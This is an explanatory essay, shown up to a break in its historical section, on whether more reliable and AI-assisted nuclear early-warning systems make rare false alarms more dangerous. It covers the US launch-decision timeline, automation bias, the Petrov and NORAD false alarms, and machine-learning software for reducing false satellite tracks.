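# Do more reliable warning systems make rare false alarms more dangerous?

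## How a missile warning becomes a decision

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and report them to a country's leaders. The United States deployed warning radars in the early 1960s and warning satellites about a decade later, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The Soviet Union's warning satellites had only recently entered service when they set off a nuclear false alarm in September 1983, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. Both countries have received other mistaken warnings during and after the Cold War, but none led to a launch.

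In several of these incidents, officers disbelieved the computer's report, and some had reason to think the equipment was new or faulty. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed debate over whether operators would still doubt a false warning. Warning systems are already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could help operators rule out false alarms but also tempt them to rely on it too much. Some analysts fear that crews would trust a dependable system so completely that they would believe its rare mistakes. Others answer that a better system is less dangerous overall because it makes fewer mistakes.

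### One warning, minute by minute

This section uses the American process as its example because Soviet and Russian practice is largely undocumented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs it for a missile fired from Russia, which takes about thirty minutes to arrive. Blair was a missile launch officer in the 1970s, and his figures are his own estimates, not an official timetable.

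About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust, which lasts only while the motor burns, for four to seven minutes. The data go at once to several command centres. The main ones are NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces from Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

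Computers then have to distinguish missiles from other sources of infrared light. Hart and Goldwater, two senators who investigated a series of false alerts, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the system did this by comparing each infrared trace with traces from earlier Soviet launches. The next step is to determine the missile's direction, because most launches threaten nobody. Crews at one Colorado base typically track between six and twenty missiles on a quiet shift, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026), a study of STRATCOM's 2011 rules for warning crews.

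By about the fourth minute, the duty crews at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. That leaves them roughly three minutes, which can be enough. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, Brown (1980) wrote that command centres had recognised that month's false displays in two to three minutes.

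If the crews report medium or high confidence, the alarm moves up through a series of conference calls, and on Blair's timeline the president joins between the fourth and the ninth minute. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference used in 1980. Duty officers held a missile display conference to review the data, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, besides 3,703 routine ones. They convened four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. A former STRATCOM commander told Knight-Boyle (2025, *All the King's Weapons*) that the modern procedure also works from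 the bottom up, although a massive surprise attack would bring in the president almost immediately.

Around the tenth minute, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the available responses and the deaths each would cause. Ground radars pick up the missile in mid-flight only after this briefing starts, between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, allowing the crews to confirm the attack. The president has until about the seventeenth minute to decide. The Pentagon checks the president's identity with a code and sends the order by about the twentieth minute. The launch crews authenticate it, and American missiles start leaving their silos at about the twenty-second. Russian warheads would begin to land five to eight minutes later.

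Experts disagree about how much of this time the president could spend thinking. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes after the briefing. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time, leaving less time for every step.

### Independent confirmation

The system's main technical defence against its own errors is to check a satellite alarm against radar, which works on a different physical principle. American officials call this independent confirmation "dual phenomenology", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives infrared satellites and radar as the standard pair. Infrared sensors detect heat, while radar bounces radio waves off solid objects, so sunlight that resembles a rocket plume in the satellite data should not also produce a radar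 echo.

The check also helps when the computers cause the error. In November 1979, a technician put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the warning spread through the command network. But the radar sites were detecting no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

On Blair's schedule, the president hears the options before the radars can detect any missiles, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president under this time pressure might order a launch without waiting for radar data.

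### Why launch on warning makes a false alarm dangerous

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after an early-warning system reports an attack but before the attack lands. Officials also call it "launch under attack", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War. The policy exists because silos are fixed targets, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. In 1970, before he became defense secretary, Harold Brown thought the prospect of a prompt launch would make a Soviet strike on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive", according to the National Security Archive.

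Unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled, and Eisenhower's planners already judged it essential not to fire one on a false warning. This is hard to guarantee because a false alarm becomes clear after about thirty minutes, when no warhead lands. A president who has decided to absorb an attack before responding can wait that long, but one who intends to launch on warning has to give the order about ten minutes earlier.

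Paul Nitze, a veteran official, was among the early critics inside government, calling launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, defenders argue that the president may delay and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They also argue that having both prompt and delayed responses deters an enemy better. Missiles on submarines might survive a first strike, so waiting would not mean losing the power to retaliate. President Putin's public remarks in October 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar posture.

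A duty crew can only send its assessment up the chain of command. Commanders can convene a conference and take precautions, but only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In June 1980, a false warning led bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The alert ended seventeen minutes after the first false display, according to a declassified record at the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that these measures were not even the beginning of a retaliatory attack.

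Many people can stop an alarm on its way up, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's launch order, and nobody can cancel it later if the alarm turns out to be false. Much therefore depends on acceptance, meaning that someone in the chain treats the alarm as real and either acts on it or passes it up as real. A president with only a few minutes to decide cannot inspect the raw data and has to rely on the confidence level that the crews assigned.

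### The terms of the argument

A **false alarm** is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A **missed attack** is a real attack that the warning system fails to report. STRATCOM's crews use the same distinction. In the rules that Hayes analysed, a report of an event that did not occur is a "false report", and a failure to release a report of a real event is a "mission failure".

**Reliability** is how often a system's output is correct. This measure can mislead when the event is rare. A smoke detector with no battery is useless, but it is right on every night without a fire, which in most houses means every night for decades. False alarms and missed attacks therefore need separate counts. A system can also be unsafe when all its parts are reliable. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing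 legs produced a normal burst of noise as they unfolded, and its software registered the noise as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The craft crashed although every component had met its specification.

**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 90 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 90 per cent chance of rain. Likewise, alarms given 90 per cent confidence should be real nine times in ten. Warning crews can test their judgement of missile launches, which are common, but they cannot learn from experience how well calibrated they are about nuclear missile attacks, because none has ever happened.

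The **base rate** is how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds. A car alarm on a quiet street rarely means a thief, because thieves break into very few cars there on any given night.

**Automation bias** is following a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, where managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence of its errors, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution. **Complacency** is watching a machine less closely because it has worked well. For example, when Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016, he grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. The paper treats both habits as automation bias, but the remedies may differ, because a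 complacent operator does not look at the other evidence, while an operator with automation bias may look at it and still follow the machine.

### Why a detector cannot avoid both errors

Every detector needs a threshold, the level of signal at which it sounds an alarm. Suppose a warning computer scores each flash of infrared light from 0 to 100 according to how closely it resembles a missile. Real missiles mostly score above 40, but some score lower because cloud hides part of the plume. Solar glare mostly scores below 60. If engineers set the threshold at 40, the computer will detect nearly every missile but also report a good deal of glare as missiles. At 60, it will report little glare but miss some missiles. No setting in between removes both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap.

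Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" and blamed it for many of the detections that crews had to evaluate and dismiss. STRATCOM's rules likewise treat the rate of mistaken reports as something operators can adjust but never bring to zero. The setting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Commanders who defend troops against short-range missiles have adopted what they call "assured" warning, accepting more false reports to get faster warning, since a false report may only send soldiers to a shelter. For an attack on the United States, the rules require "unambiguous" warning.

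Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. A better sensor, or a better program for reading its signals, can reduce both errors because it separates the scores for attacks more clearly from the scores for harmless events. The claim that AI would improve missile warning is a claim that it would make this kind of improvement.

### Risk per alarm and total risk

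A more reliable warning system could make false alarms more dangerous in two senses. People could become more likely to believe each false alarm, or the chance of a launch on a false alarm over ten or twenty years could rise. The long-term chance depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people believe and act on each one, so it can fall even if people become more likely to believe each alarm.

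A more reliable warning system can make people more likely to act on each false alarm and still lead to fewer needless responses. Suppose the smoke detector in a block of flats gives fifty false alarms a year, and the tenants, who are used to them, evacuate for one in fifty. The landlord then installs a better detector that gives one false alarm every five years, and the tenants now evacuate every time. Each false alarm is fifty times as likely to empty the building, but needless evacuations fall from one a year to one every five years.

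The new detector can also increase the number of needless evacuations. If the tenants had left for only one in five hundred of the old detector's alarms, they would have evacuated needlessly once in ten years, and the new detector would double that number. The two cases differ only in how sceptical the tenants were before the change. For missile warning, the equivalent question is how much officers doubted the old alarms, and whether that doubt or something else kept those alarms from going further.

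## The case that a trusted system is more dangerous when it fails

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight had triggered the satellites' sensors. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, attributes his decision partly to his experience of unreliable equipment. It notes that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service and that Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

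Several analysts fear that if the satellites had worked without a fault for ten years, an officer in Petrov's position would have believed the warning. Kania (2018) wrote in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that an officer facing the same decision today might be "considerably less willing to question the machine".

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

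1. Officers doubted false alarms because they knew that their warning systems had faults (a historical claim).
2. A long record of correct reports removes this reason for doubt, and people stop questioning the system (a psychological claim).
3. No warning system is free of error, so even a very good one will eventually give a false alarm (a statistical claim).
4. The errors that remain will mostly occur in conditions that neither the designers nor the crews have met before (also a statistical claim).
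5. Therefore, when the rare false alarm comes, it will reach people who no longer question the system, and they will probably accept it.

Most people who make this argument leave out some of its steps. Its conclusion is about how dangerous each false alarm is, and it doesn't establish whether total risk goes up or down.

### Did officers doubt because of known faults?

The historical premise rests mainly on Petrov's case. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he knew the system was new and relatively untested. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. If he was that uncertain, a little more trust in the satellites might have changed his report.

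But Petrov had other reasons for doubt, such as the small number of missiles, and these would have been just as good if the satellites had had a perfect record. The premise is true only if the known faults made the difference, so that Petrov would have reported an attack on the same evidence if he had trusted the system. It also has to hold for other officers, including the Americans who dismissed false displays in 1979 and 1980.

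The doubt may also have come from Petrov's character and training. Unal and colleagues stress his scientific background and quote Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, who thought nobody had conditioned Petrov to accept "computers' assessments as final". Kania adds that another officer on duty that night might have trusted the system despite its faults. If she is right, knowing about the faults made doubt possible but did not guarantee it, and an institution could lose its doubters by choosing different officers as well as by improving its machines.

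### Does a good record remove the doubt?

Horowitz and colleagues argue that people are slow to trust information from a machine, but once they believe it works, they become more willing to surrender their judgement to it, even when there is evidence that it is wrong in a particular case. They cite flight-simulator experiments and the American Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

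Kania adds that some trust in warning systems can come from outside the military. People increasingly rely on algorithms in daily life, and she expects automation bias to spread as they get used to doing so. On her account, a young officer might already have some trust in a warning system before the first shift.

Officers are partly justified in believing a more accurate system more readily, because its alarms are more likely to be true. But an officer with a well-founded habit of believing the system will still accept its report when it is wrong. Overtrust, meaning more trust than the error rate justifies, would make matters worse, though the argument works to some extent without it.

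A new system could quickly build up a long record of correct reports about test missiles and space rockets, but it would have no record on nuclear attacks. The premise is true only if crews who have learned to trust the system's reports of the launches they see every day also trust its report of an attack, which they have never seen.

For trust to make a false alarm more dangerous, it also has to persist despite contrary evidence or stop people from looking for it. A crew that trusts its satellites but sees nothing on radar has a reason to hesitate. And the trust has to extend beyond the duty crew to the generals and presidents who rely on the crew's stated confidence.

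Horowitz and colleagues contrast automation bias with the opposite fault, a "trust gap", in which people are unwilling to rely on machines even when the machines perform better than people. They cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better. People also lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing each make a mistake.

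This finding could help the argument by explaining why officers who had seen a warning computer fail were so ready to disbelieve it, and why they might lose that readiness once failures became rare. But it could also hurt the argument, because it suggests that a single well-publicised false alarm could bring the doubt back. The premise therefore fits best where a system has gone many years without a visible mistake, or where the crews never hear about its mistakes.

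### Will there always be errors, and of what kind?

Kania calls errors in complex systems "not only probable, but probably inevitable", and Unal and colleagues tell decision-makers to accept that failure is always possible. Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic except in very narrow applications. NASA came close with the space shuttle, but it needed teams of engineers and a laborious process to check about 500,000 lines of code, and the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines.

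It is easy to show that a false alarm is possible, but the argument also requires one to be reasonably likely while the system is in use. If a system gave one false warning of attack per century on average, the chance of at least one in forty years of service would be about one in three. If it gave one every ten thousand years, the chance would be about 0.4 per cent, and a false alarm would be possible but not very worrying. Nobody can measure such a low rate by waiting for errors, so estimates of it have to rest on testing and knowledge of how the system works.

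The premise about unfamiliar conditions follows from how engineers improve a system. They find and remove the causes of past errors, which leaves the causes that nobody has thought of or been able to test. Horowitz and colleagues give an example from 2007, when a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line.

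Older automated systems follow rules that people have written, and they fail in situations the rules don't cover. Machine-learning systems find patterns in data and fail in situations unlike their training data. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, call this "brittle failure" and explain why missile warning is especially vulnerable to it. Engineers have recordings of many ballistic missile launches, but for newer missiles they may have to add simulated data. They have very little data on how early-warning systems fail, because such failures have been rare.

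The confidence a system reports may not help people spot its errors. Horowitz and colleagues report that an attacker can feed false data to a neural network, the type of program behind most recent AI, and make it misidentify the data with high confidence. Kania warns that an opponent could exploit this weakness.

The argument holds only if the unforeseen fault also produces something that looks like an attack. Many faults would blank a screen or fill it with nonsense, and no crew would take that for a Soviet strike. The NORAD training tape of 1979 and the sunlight that misled Petrov's satellites are closer to the kind of fault required. The more a fault looks like a real attack, the less a crew can tell from the display alone, and the more important it is that someone checks another source.

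### Disagreement among those who share the worry

Hruby and Miller accept most of these premises but reach a different conclusion. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, they agree that people may trust AI too much, that training data for warning systems are sparse and that crews may find it hard to notice an error. But they judge that AI would probably make the nuclear balance more stable if states added it to existing early-warning systems and managed the risks. They want systems that people can understand and that engineers test continuously, and in 2021 they thought that neither such systems nor the necessary test procedures existed.

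Horowitz and colleagues think that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. In 2019 they doubted that cautious government bureaucracies would be among the first to use machine learning for nuclear operations. They worry most about states that fear losing the ability to retaliate after a first strike, because those states have the most reason to accept a risky system.

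The 2025 Chatham House article instead emphasizes how hard it is to explain a neural network's decisions, and warns that this could make a false positive devastating. An officer might want to check the system and be unable to, which is a different problem from seeing no need to check. Petrov understood his computer well enough to debug it, but a modern officer with the same doubts might have no way to investigate them in the time available.

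The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) responds to a proposal by American experts to give AI control of nuclear weapons. It names automation bias as a risk, but also raises the possibility that no officer would be there to doubt a warning. It calls it uncertain "at the least" whether an AI would have decided as Petrov did.

### Why the other safeguards might weaken too

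Governments often answer these worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes the final decision. The United States made this promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Scharre support the policy but think a person's presence is not enough, because it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly recognise a fault and take control. Horowitz and colleagues add that people who rely on automation may lose the skills they would need to take over.

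Hruby and Miller warn that people may not have time to work out an independent answer before a decision is due. On Blair's timeline, the American duty crews have about three minutes.

The procedure can also let a warning proceed unless an officer objects. According to Hruby and Miller, the Russian system automatically warns the leadership when it detects a launch. The duty officer reports separately that the warning has gone out and can argue that it should go no further. An officer who doubts the alarm therefore has to make a case against it within minutes, while one who trusts it can let it proceed.

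Efforts to build trust could add to the problem. Kania wants operators to trust AI enough to use it well without relying on it too much, and she sees creating such a culture as a serious challenge. Training designed to overcome the trust gap might push crews too far the other way. Explanations, which engineers usually offer as a cure for overtrust, could also increase it. Depp and Scharre imagine a program that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. A report of "fueling" may lead an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" gives the analyst a conclusion that the data may not support. A fluent explanation could likewise make a wrong report more persuasive. Testing this would require comparing how many errors operators catch with and without explanations.

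Finally, leaders who trust a system may ask for fewer checks on it. Hruby and Miller describe a plan that could tempt them. If one satellite detected a launch from a site where another had already seen preparations, the system could send an alert before radar confirmed the launch. Leaders would gain time to think and could adjust their options if no confirmation arrived, but they would begin deliberating based on satellite data alone.

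Hruby and Miller also report that in 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the American military command responsible for defending the homeland, argued before Congress for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster. People on the loop supervise a system while it works but don't have to approve each step. This part of the argument depends on what governments do. The evidence for it would be a government that shortened or dropped a check because its warning system had become more reliable.

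## The case that better systems mean fewer dangerous errors

Petrov had to decide whether to believe a missile warning only because the satellite system had registered sunlight as missile launches. If better software had filtered out the sunlight, no officer would have had to make that decision. The case for improving warning systems starts with the fact that when engineers prevent a false alarm, nobody, from the duty crew to the president, has to recognise it within minutes.

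Scepticism is also a poor safeguard to rely on, because it depends on who is on shift. If nine in ten officers would reject a convincing false alarm, and three such alarms came on different officers' shifts, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one officer would accept one. Officers who distrust the equipment will also doubt its true reports.

The Cold War incidents support this side of the argument more than they first appear to. In 1979 officers could dismiss the attack on their screens because radar sites were detecting no missiles. According to Depp and Scharre, Petrov also considered that Soviet radars had not picked up any missiles. In both cases, trust in one part of the system gave people reason to doubt another. If the radars had often missed real launches, the lack of a radar detection would have been much weaker evidence of a false alarm.

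### The optimists' arguments

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) divide writers on nuclear automation into optimists and pessimists in *Out of the Loop*. The optimists expect AI to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer false alarms would make a mistaken launch less likely. Better detection would also make a surprise strike less likely to succeed, giving an enemy less reason to try one. AI can process far more data in a few minutes than a crew can, and more accurate and timely warnings would give leaders more time to consider their response. Optimists also suggest using AI to find weaknesses in a country's own nuclear communications and to check satellite images for breaches of arms control agreements.

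Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in 2019, arguing that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave very little time to respond, and that the United States may need an AI system that retaliates automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz note that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use. The case for accurate warning does not depend on Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and partly undercuts it, because leaders who learn of an attack early and reliably have less need for a machine that retaliates without them. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, also disputes their claim about time, pointing out that Russia's hypersonic glider, the Avangard, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so would give leaders more warning.

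The narrower claim about warning has wide support. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, said on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, but that the decision to fire must stay with the president. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that many of the experts who fear AI will push people out of nuclear decisions also accept that better warning could make a crisis more stable.

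Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has already made nuclear power plants and airliners safer. The comparison is limited because engineers can learn from many flights but not from nuclear attacks.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may become less common as people gain experience with AI, which would be a reason to worry less about overtrust. Critics predict nearly the opposite, that crews will check less as a system builds up a good record. A later section covers experiments with reliable machines that bear on this disagreement.

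### What distrust costs

The most obvious danger of a distrusted warning system is that someone will dismiss a real attack. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, but a conventional attack provides an example. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant who took the call was expecting American bombers from California and told the soldiers not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. The lieutenant had no particular complaint about the radar, so the case shows the danger of dismissing a true alarm rather than the effect of unreliable equipment.

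Failing to detect a nuclear attack would do the most harm to a country that relied on silos, because its missiles might not survive to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that a country without vulnerable silos runs less risk from a false alarm, because it has no silo missiles to launch on warning.

Leaders also need to trust a warning system when it reports nothing. O'Brien writes that American warning systems exist as much to reassure leaders that they are not under attack as to alert them when they are. In a crisis, a president who trusts the sensors can treat an empty screen as evidence that no missiles are coming, and wait. If the president suspects that the sensors are missing launches, the empty screen offers little reassurance, and the president may feel pressure to act first.

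O'Brien's historical example comes from intelligence analysis rather than missile detection. In 1962, American cameras photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, so during the missile crisis American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that the CIA held strong evidence of warheads there. O'Brien thinks automated sorting could have connected the photographs almost at once. He wants this kind of help from AI but firmly opposes automated launch.

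Leaders who fear that an attack will catch them unprepared may choose more dangerous protection. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on, its sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system found no working link to the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed authority to launch to a more junior officer in a protected bunker. Depp and Scharre explain that Perimeter was meant to let leaders take more time, because retaliation would follow even if they died while waiting. It also created a new way for nuclear war to start by accident. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011.

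Better warning might partly reduce the appeal of such devices. Perimeter protected against the death of the leadership, which can happen even after a correct and timely warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* tentatively agrees with Horowitz and colleagues that states confident they can retaliate are less likely to take risks with AI. But that confidence depends on submarines, mobile missiles and communications as well as sensors.

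Fear can also lead governments to adopt poor warning tools. Soviet officials used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selected data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. Schwartz and Horowitz report that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

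Finally, frequent false alarms take up the crews' time and attention. American crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about one every seven minutes, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article from the Space Force command that buys the satellites. Sodders also reports some 1,200 false events for every real one, which would mean only five or six real events a month. Hayes's figure of six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift is far higher, so the two sources are probably counting different things. The workload is heavy on either count, but neither source measures how tired the crews become or whether they miss anything as a result.

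### How AI would remove false alarms

Engineers hope to use AI in four ways to separate missiles from harmless events more clearly.

One method is to classify **tracks**, the paths that software pieces together from successive detections of what seems to be one object. Engineers train a program on thousands of old tracks already known to be real or false. The program learns which combinations of features, such as speed, shape and altitude, distinguish the two groups, and it scores each new track accordingly. For example, a rocket climbs and gathers speed in a way that a patch of reflected sunlight does not.

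Programs can also compare infrared signatures, the heat patterns of burning rocket motors, as the American system did in 1980. Machine learning could let these programs weigh many more features of each signature at once.

Third, Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that point to a malfunction. If one satellite suddenly reported a hundred launches while another with the same view reported none, the program could flag the first as faulty. This would address the technical failures that have caused several past alarms.

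The fourth is **fusion**, combining data from satellites, radars and intelligence reports into a single assessment. Much sensor data goes unused. In 2022 General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, told FedScoop that his command processed only about 2 per cent of the data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars across Alaska and Canada. A NORAD programme called Pathfinder was applying AI to all of the data.

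Chatham House and VanHerck both expect faster analysis to give leaders more time to decide. Leaders will gain that time only if the rest of the process does not speed up too. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that the head of Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, wants AI to speed up decisions. Missile defence needs quick decisions because an interceptor launched late is useless. If nuclear commanders adopted the same approach, they might lose the minutes that better warning had saved.

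### What the United States has fielded, tested and requested

The best-documented project is Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It classifies tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that detect launches by American adversaries. The idea won an internal Space Force competition, which provided $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget. According to Sodders, a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that the software could remove 80 per cent of the false tracks without discarding any real event. *Ground Systems*, a page on Northrop Grumman's website, gives the reduction as 70 per cent.

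If the software worked as well in service, crews would face a potential missile event about every half hour instead of every seven minutes. But the result for real events is harder to interpret, because Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If the sample contained 1,200 false tracks for each real one, as the crews' normal workload does, it held only about 83 real tracks. A program that discarded one real launch in a hundred would have a better than 40 per cent chance of discarding none of those 83. The engineers may well have included many more real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

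Accounts also differ on what operators would see. Sodders writes that the software would reduce the false events "presented to operators". But John Stengel, who directs the work at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would label a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. If the software hides tracks, crews save time but cannot recover a real launch that the software has discarded. If it only labels them, crews can correct its mistakes, but they still have to look at every track and may come to follow the labels.

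Northrop Grumman planned to deliver the software in early 2025, and Reim expected crews to start using it that year (*New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*). Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have announced that they did.

A different system entered service in September 2025, when the squadron that operates the warning satellites from Colorado accepted new processing software under a programme called FORGE. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, says the software is faster and more accurate, but does not mention AI. The contractor, SciTec (2025), says the software uses AI and machine learning throughout and makes the system far more sensitive, so that it detects "more and stealthier threats sooner". Neither announcement gives a rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

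Stengel said that crews need machine learning because space sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive. Part of the gain from AI may therefore only offset the extra errors from more sensitive sensors.

*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired its last two missile warning satellites of a 1970s design and is preparing to field a new network. A program trained on data from one generation of satellites may make different mistakes with data from the next, so engineers will have to test it again.

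The most ambitious plan is still only a request. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI tools that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The tools should produce "confidence-scored alerts" and display new data within five seconds, and ideally two, according to Military Times. They should work whether analysts make each decision, people only supervise, or the process is fully automated. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the tools must also work with degraded data and that companies would demonstrate them in an unclassified test environment. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

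The request covers missile threats in general, including battlefield ones, and does not specify nuclear warning. The system's confidence scores for a nuclear attack would be as hard to calibrate as the crews' judgements.

All of these figures and claims come from the military or its contractors, and they concern potential missile events, thousands of which crews dismiss every month. Nobody has published how often the American system wrongly reports a nuclear attack, with or without AI. Software that classifies satellite tracks also would not have prevented the 1979 false alarm, which came from a training tape.

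### The reply: an average can hide the worst errors

Critics of AI in nuclear warning can accept all the reported gains and still object that software most easily removes the false tracks that look least like missiles, many of which an experienced operator would probably have dismissed anyway. The remaining false tracks would tend to look more like a real launch. The average error rate could fall by 80 per cent while the few errors capable of deceiving a general remained just as common.

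The remaining errors might also be harder to recognise because AI can make them more convincing. Truthout's *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used AI to work out what a ship from China was carrying, and the AI wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapon. The military sent up aircraft and was preparing to board the ship before anyone discovered the mistake. The account rests on unnamed sources and concerns a written intelligence report rather than sensor data from a missile warning system, but people acted on a specific and plausible claim before checking it.

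*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* applies the objection to the 1979 incident. A realistic training tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI that combined all the warning data to judge whether an attack was under way would "almost certainly" have accepted the tape as real and given leaders false confidence. Someone had to look beyond the data on the tape to recognise the mistake.

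Supporters of AI have an answer to this, but it depends on how engineers connect the system. An AI that received live data directly from the radar sites could have compared them with the tape and flagged the contradiction, perhaps faster than the officers did. If it had received all its data through the computer running the tape, it would have had nothing to compare and would have reported an attack. Officers would have had a reason to believe it because it handled ordinary launches more accurately.

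## What made Cold War officers doubt their alarms

The argument that more reliable warning systems make false alarms more dangerous starts from the claim that Cold War officers rejected false alarms because they knew their equipment was unreliable. But if they rejected the alarms because other sensors showed no missiles, or because the reported attack made no sense, officers could still reject false alarms from more reliable equipment.

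Testing the claim requires a strict definition of distrust. An officer distrusts his computer only if he discounts its report because of what he already knew, such as its earlier failures or lack of testing. Noticing that the computer is displaying nonsense does not count, because an officer who trusted it completely might notice that too.

Officers normally disbelieved their alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter that the warning system had given seven false alarms since 1960, and that the NORAD commander's assessed confidence had been "no" every time. The memorandum does not include the commanders' reasons, but there is enough evidence to reconstruct why people disbelieved five alarms: one in 1960, two in the autumn of 1979, one in June 1980 and Petrov's in 1983.

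### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet attack to NORAD with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. Its pulses were strong enough to return from the Moon, but they took about two and a half seconds, far longer than an echo from a missile would. A radar that sends pulses in steady succession can match such a late echo to a more recent pulse, and so place the object much closer than it is. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on the runways and a phone call that got Holmes, an engineer on the radar project, out of bed.

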